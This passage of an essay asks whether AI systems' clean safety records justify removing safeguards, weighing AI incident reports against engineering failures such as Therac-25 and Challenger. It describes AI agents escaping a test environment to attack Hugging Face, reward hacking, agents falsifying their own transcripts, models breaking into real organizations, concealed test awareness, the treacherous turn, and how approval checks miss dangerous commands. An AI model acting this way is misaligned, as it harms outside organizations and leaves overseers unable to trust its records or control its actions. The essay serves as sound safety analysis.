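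Anthropic added that this was "not a fully general form of argument" and could not show that all future models would be safe. The argument depends on experience with a similar model that is not much less capable, and on people having looked hard for warning signs in that model's behaviour. In Norton's terms, Anthropic named the facts that would make the earlier model's record representative of the new model, so others could dispute those facts.

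METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a companion report in which Anthropic made the same argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR says it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But it thought the changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 were too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one.

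METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. In April, Anthropic (2026) judged the risk from its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. Redwood Research reports that Anthropic concluded the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". But a 24-hour round of tests before employees started using the model had also missed its most concerning behaviour, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release). Anthropic discovered that behaviour by monitoring employees' use of the model.

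In this case, Anthropic learned more from real use than from testing, which supports giving weight to deployment records. This was because people were monitoring that use. Without monitoring, the same weeks of use would have produced a cleaner record and taught Anthropic less.

### Failures that took months to discover

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Mistakes in setting up the tests had let the models reach real targets. The breaches dated back to April, but a count of known incidents made in June would have included none of them.

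Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned, meaning at odds with what their developers intended, but narrow in scope. The models never stopped working on their assigned exercise, none hid evidence, and in some cases a model tried to stop. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible, but it is again a claim about behaviour in conditions other than those in which the failure occurred.

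OpenAI also learned of a failure late. One of its agents reached non-public Australian files in June, and the company found out in August.

A safeguard can also be missing for months. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Someone who saw no misuse in those conversations might have partly credited the filters.

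In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Some of the evidence for the higher rating had existed since April, but nobody had taken it into account.

Unnoticed failures weaken a clean record, as the earlier correction for the share of errors noticed showed. Delays in noticing failures also make the newest part of a record the least reliable. If the hospital processed its million orders at a steady rate over a year, and serious errors usually took three months to come to light, the managers would know little about errors in the last 250,000 orders. If use of the system had been doubling every three months, about half of all its orders would fall in those last three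 months. AI use often grows quickly, so the largest part of a record can be the part that people have had the least time to examine.

### Whether the July attack came without warning

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on transcripts and messages that OpenAI made available. It reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

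A supporter of the difference-in-kind view might expect such a failure to come without warning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that there were warnings:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
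- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating through the same service. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the service had failed, OpenAI found that someone had taken control of it during the tests. It made repairs and resumed testing two days later.
- On 8 July, agents found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

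The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Nobody had put together the evidence in the transcripts, and the company estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

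As with Waymo's freeway repairs, closing one route did not remove the tendency behind the failure.

The agents' motive also connects the attack with earlier, smaller misbehaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how an automated scorer would judge their work. Many had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers but expected the scorer to reject answers not obtained in the intended way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so the attack gained them nothing.

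Reward hacking is when a model earns credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI describes it as a long-standing problem that affects all current leading models. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received credit, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more common as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorized communication had also increased.

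Anthropic's February report mentions similar minor misbehaviour. In rare cases, Opus 4.6 sent emails without permission to finish a task, and in internal trials it was aggressive about acquiring account access tokens. Later Claude models broke into real organizations while trying to finish an exercise.

If small violations make a large one more likely, then looking for them carefully and finding none should lower an observer's estimate of the chance of a serious failure. The record is then informative, so the strict difference-in-kind view is wrong about this type of failure. Suppose, for example, that half of all models commit small violations, and 18% of those later cause a serious incident. If 10% of all models cause one, only 2% of the models without small violations do. A record free of small violations would then be good evidence that a model won't cause a serious incident, provided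 that someone had looked for them.

The July attack supports this argument only in part. Every leading model engages in reward hacking, so that behaviour can't distinguish the model that attacked Hugging Face from those that didn't. A rise in serious violations during training might distinguish them, but OpenAI's figures come from a run that contributed to the attacking model and include no comparison with runs whose models caused no incident. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and examine whether it emerged suddenly.

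People also recognize warnings more easily afterwards. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence about how much the attack had surprised her. Reward hacking was well known by then, and she knew about the small violations, but she had not expected one this large.

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required several unusual conditions at once: the agents faced impossible tasks, kept working for a very long time and received messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. OpenAI's figures show how much the impossible tasks mattered. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one.

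A record of only solvable tasks would have looked far better but revealed much less. The off-distribution episodes here are tasks with no legitimate solution, and the managers could count how many similar tasks are in the hospital's record. During a shortage, an agent that has to find a drug for every patient may get an order that it can't fill by any permitted means. If it has always been able to fill its orders, nobody knows whether it would report the problem or break a rule.

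OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments, it restored the instructions and software that surround its coding agent when customers use it, and the tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. A clean record with customers, like the hospital's countersigned orders, is therefore evidence about the model and its safeguards together.

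These facts do not make the attack evidence that AI differs in kind from natural intelligence. People also cheat on impossible assignments, especially when their colleagues do, and they sometimes commit a serious offence to hide a minor one. The attack was unusual because the agents were fast and numerous, and none of them stopped the others.

The attack also cast doubt on the records themselves. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler changes. The calculations about clean records assume that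 failures go unnoticed by accident, but an agent that edits its own transcript could deliberately hide the failures that matter.

### Good behaviour that depends on being watched

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more serious version of this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). If an AI has goals its developers would reject, and understands that they would shut it down or retrain it for acting on them, it has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to resist. Bostrom called the moment when it stops behaving well the treacherous turn. He imagined decades in which smarter systems cause fewer accidents, leading people to believe that greater intelligence makes AI safer. The scaling view interprets a clean record in much the same way, but on Bostrom's account a trustworthy system and one waiting until it could resist its developers would produce the same record.

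In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the problem as a gap between before and after an AI becomes able to overpower people. Its developers can observe and correct its failures only before that point, so what they learn has to work the first time under new conditions afterwards. In this version, an AI that isn't pretending might still behave well only because it has never had the opportunity to do anything else, and neither the AI nor its developers would know what it would do if it had one.

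A treacherous turn does not depend on a difference in kind either. Employees work differently when the manager is in the room, and embezzlers often have excellent records until an audit. An AI would need to be able to work out who is watching and what the observers will do, which people can already do. Someone could believe that scaling is bringing AI closer to natural minds and worry about the treacherous turn for that reason.

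In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, addresses the gap. He distinguishes safe inputs, on which an AI has no chance of escaping human control, from dangerous inputs, on which it has some chance. He accepts that developers can't learn by trial and error on dangerous inputs, but he argues that they can study in depth how a model's behaviour carries over from some safe inputs to quite different ones. They can make predictions, test them and improve their methods until they have good reason to expect good behaviour on dangerous inputs. He treats pretence as a separate problem that developers have to rule out first, because a model that is pretending will behave well on every safe input.

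The experiments on image models give this programme mixed support, because accuracy in new conditions was often, but not always, predictable. A pretending AI would also violate Miller and colleagues' assumption that the change in conditions doesn't depend on the model, because it would choose when to change its behaviour.

In its February report, Anthropic accepts that a model might decide it couldn't risk being caught, and that good behaviour in high-stakes use would then be insufficient evidence of safe goals. It considers this very unlikely for current models, because it would expect less skilful models to try something similar first and fail visibly. The July attack fits that expectation in one way. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and altering records, and their attempts were easy to recognize when read, although people read most of them only after the attack.

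For pretence to succeed, a model has to know when people are testing it. Williams and colleagues measured this by giving GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests, depending on the type of test, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

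Suppose a model misbehaves in one in ten of the tests that it mistakes for real use, and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 98.9% of tests, it will mistake only about 11 in a thousand for real use, and will have about a 31% chance of a clean record over the thousand. If it recognizes every test, its record will always be clean.

A model that can sort transcripts when asked may not wonder about tests while it works, or act on its suspicions, but there is some evidence that models do both. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal workings and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Anthropic also reported that reasoning about tests had a moderate effect on Opus 4.6's behaviour, mainly on how willing it was to cooperate with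 misuse.

Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations, so a model has little basis for treating the two differently. But most old conversations offer no opportunity to do serious harm. Tests that do are usually artificial, which may let a model recognize them.

In the hospital, the pharmacist's countersignature is a sign that someone is checking the system's approvals. The managers could mix dangerous orders from old files into the usual orders for a week and falsely tell the system that nobody will review its approvals, while a pharmacist checks every approved order before it reaches a patient. If the system approved more of the dangerous orders than in an ordinary week, the managers would know that its good record had depended on the check. If it approved no more than usual, they would have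 some evidence that the record hadn't depended on the check, but weaker evidence if the system could detect the test.

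## Case histories: safeguards relaxed because nothing had gone wrong

Engineers faced the same decision as the hospital managers long before anyone used AI to approve medication. A radiotherapy machine, a rocket and the Space Shuttle all failed after people dropped a safeguard, skipped a test or loosened a standard, partly because earlier machines or flights had done well.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had come to trust the machine's software.

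AECL and a French partner had built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 by adding computers to machines that could work without them. Both kept their hardware interlocks, and the Therac-20 also had independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL reused some of the older software in the Therac-25 but decided not to duplicate all the interlocks, so patients' safety depended more on the software.

In 1983, AECL analysed the safety of its new machine, the Therac-25, but left out any remaining programming errors because it reasoned that extensive testing, including use on treatment machines, had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

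Some Therac-25s had been running since 1983, apparently without incident, when a patient in Georgia told her technician that the machine had burned her. The technician replied that this was impossible. In February 1986, the manufacturer, AECL, told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred, although it had dealt with an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier and blamed it on a faulty switch. The record stayed clean partly because people who thought overdoses were impossible did not count the ones they heard about.

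AECL found a programming error in the Therac-25 after two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The Therac-20 contained the same error, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, but its hardware interlocks had limited the consequences. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, later found that this error explained why fuses kept blowing on a Therac-20 when new students used it.

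AECL needed the evidence from those fuses because the older machines' record covered treatments in which hardware could stop a dangerous beam. AECL could have asked how often it had. The error also took effect only when an operator corrected an entry within about eight seconds. It became more likely as operators got faster at typing, so early use by slower typists was poor evidence about later use.

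### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. Its guidance units, which measured the rocket's angle and movement, were almost the same as those on Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault lay in software that aligned each unit before launch. This software kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which had let earlier Ariane rockets restart an interrupted countdown quickly, but Ariane 5 didn't need this feature. The board presumed the engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

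The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 4's path kept the value well below that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value became too large and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

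Ariane 4 flights never reached the conditions that would trigger this fault, so a thousand more successful ones would not have revealed it. An engineer could have found it without any flights by comparing the new rocket's expected velocity with the software's limit.

The engineers identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, but protected only four, to save computing capacity. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project's partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the requirements for the guidance units. They had planned to include real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

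The board also criticized the project's more general assumption that software is correct until someone shows it to be at fault. It preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct. A clean record is enough to justify leaving software alone under the project's assumption, but under the board's, engineers also have to show that the record covers the conditions the software will meet next.

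### Challenger

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Gas had damaged or passed the seals on earlier flights. In *An Accident Rooted in History*, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recounts how managers at NASA and its contractor failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk."

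In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that NASA officials often accepted a risk because the shuttle had survived it before. When hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius, they claimed a safety factor of three, because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut about three times as deep. Feynman replied that engineers had not designed the rings to erode at all. If a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

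He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The comparison is slightly too harsh, because a roulette player already knows how many bullets are in the gun, so surviving teaches him nothing about the odds. NASA didn't know its odds, so each safe flight was some evidence that they were good.

The shuttle's 24 safe flights were very weak evidence that the risk was low, however. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights was about 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were, so the clean record favoured the managers' figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

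The damaged seals contained much more information. According to extracts from the commission's report in the Los Angeles Times (1986), seals showed heat damage or leakage on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every colder launch. Challenger took off at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any earlier flight. The commission plotted the flights with seal trouble against temperature, then added the flights without it. The undamaged flights were all warm ones, which can't be seen by looking only at the damaged flights. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* adds that the contractor had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, and that the people who made the final decision didn't know this.

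Feynman also found that NASA had changed what counted as a failure. US aviation regulators treated a cracked turbine blade as a failed one. Inspectors found cracks in many of the shuttle's engine blades, but NASA came to count only a complete break as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. The hospital managers could likewise improve their record by no longer counting a wrong dose as serious if the patient recovers.

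Feynman thought NASA checked its flight software far better. A separate group tried to find errors in each new version, and had found unexpected ones only about six times. Managors had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests as unnecessary so late in the programme. Feynman said NASA should resist, because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. The tests were part of the careful work that kept errors rare, so the low number of errors was a poor reason to stop testing.

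### What belongs to the safeguard

Of these cases, only the Therac-25 involved removing a physical safeguard, so it is the closest to the hospital's. The system and the pharmacist produced the million clean orders together. Errors she corrects, like failures nobody notices, don't appear in a record of harm, so the limit of three per million applies only to the wrong approvals she misses. If she misses half of them, the system makes at most six per million orders, but if she misses only one in a hundred, it could be making 300. So the more of its errors she catches, the less the managers can learn from the record about how the system would do without her.

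To learn more, they need a count of her corrections, like Waymo's estimate of the crashes its safety drivers had prevented. But even a complete count would describe the system with the countersignature in place, and removing it changes the context.

We can't tell from these accidents how often relaxing a safeguard is a mistake. People investigated them because they ended badly, and there is no official inquiry when engineers remove an unnecessary interlock and nothing happens. The accidents may not be typical either. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from missing requirements and mishandled conditions, as with Ariane 5, rather than from coding errors like those in the Therac-25.

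None of these cases involved a difference in kind between minds. Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 ran nearly the same guidance software, and another case involved a rubber seal. The cases support the difference-in-kind view's warning about clean records, but not its explanation of why AI would fail.

### Twin-engine flights over oceans

Regulators have also successfully relaxed a safeguard because of a good record. For decades, US rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, measured at their speed on one engine. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) reports that the agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. Extended flights increased from fewer than 1,000 a month worldwide in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the rate of in-flight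 engine shutdowns fell by more than half.

The evidence for these steps included failures, unlike a clean record. For approval based on service experience, the FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours for each combination of aircraft and engine. It accepted at most about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute flights and 0.02 for 180-minute flights. Over 250,000 hours, an engine that just met the first limit would have had about 12 shutdowns, and one that just met the second would have had five. The FAA could therefore measure a failure rate, and it also examined the cause of each shutdown and required corrections.

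The stricter standard more than made up for the longer distance. If engines fail independently, then at the first rate a plane that has lost one engine has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the other in the next two hours. At the second rate, the chance over three hours is about 1 in 17,000.

An engine also runs much the same over the ocean as over land, so shutdowns near airports were good evidence about shutdowns far from them. Nobody has shown that a medication system handles a shortage much as it handles an ordinary week.

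The FAA added other safeguards as it relaxed the distance limit. For example, aircraft needed at least three independent generators and enough fire suppression in the cargo hold for the longest possible diversion. An airline normally had to fly 120-minute routes for a year before it could fly 180-minute ones. The FAA kept monitoring shutdowns afterwards and could withdraw an approval.

The weak point was the assumption that the two engines would fail independently. In 1983 and 2001, twin-engine airliners ran out of fuel and lost power in both engines, the first after a loading error and the second after a leak. Both landed safely, which the FAA called extremely lucky. Its 2007 rule required new designs for extended flights to warn the crew about low fuel. If the FAA had counted only deaths, it could have treated both flights as successes.

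Regulators did not always require a service record either. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a way to approve a new aircraft for extended flights without one, provided the manufacturer showed that the design avoided flaws found in earlier aircraft and tested it rigorously. According to Airways Magazine, European regulators approved the 777 for only 120 minutes and wanted trouble-free experience before allowing 180.

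In the same 2007 rule, the FAA also rejected an argument from a clean record. Operators of planes with three or four engines said that 35 years of experience showed they needed no new rules for long flights. The FAA answered that conditions had changed. More flights were crossing remote and polar regions, and some airports that crews had relied on in emergencies had closed.

A Boeing study found that a four-engine plane on a 16-hour route, carrying normal fuel reserves, could reach neither its destination nor the airport it had left if it lost cabin pressure between about 7 and 12.5 hours into the flight. It would have to descend to a lower altitude, where it would burn more fuel. A long record of flights near suitable airports would not have revealed this problem, because a plane that lost pressure could have landed at one of them.

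### How people respond to a good record

A good record can also make people worse at checking a system. In a 1993 experiment, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to perform simulated flight tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and to step in when it missed a fault. Participants caught only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the faults, so the flight tasks had drawn the other participants' attention away from the gauges.

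Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A pharmacist who sees very few bad approvals might become less likely to notice the next one, even if she is as conscientious as before.

Users of AI agents give up some checks as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asked users to approve each action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

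But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests they had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, although many interruptions had little to do with danger. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have given it harder tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that programmers can test an agent's work fairly easily, and that checking may be harder in fields such as medicine.

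Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requested actions were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they paid more attention when a decision seemed important.

To test this more directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 people for a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses an AI model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

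Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A pharmacist responsible for real patients might be far more careful, but the decline within a session is still a warning.

The automatic check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the automatic check's, they would have refused about 16. Asking these testers to review the commands it approved would therefore have added very little protection.

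Anthropic replaced one check with another, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, whereas the hospital managers propose to have no check at all. Its decision is therefore weak support for dropping the countersignature, even if the pharmacist now approves almost everything without reading it and little would be lost by letting her stop.

If the pharmacist's attention declined over the million orders, the early ones would reflect the system and an alert pharmacist, while the latest would reflect something closer to the system alone. The later orders would then be better evidence for the managers' plan, provided that someone would have noticed any harm. But the managers could use them this way only if they knew how her attention had changed. Airport security services measure their screeners' attention by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays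 of real bags and recording how many they catch.
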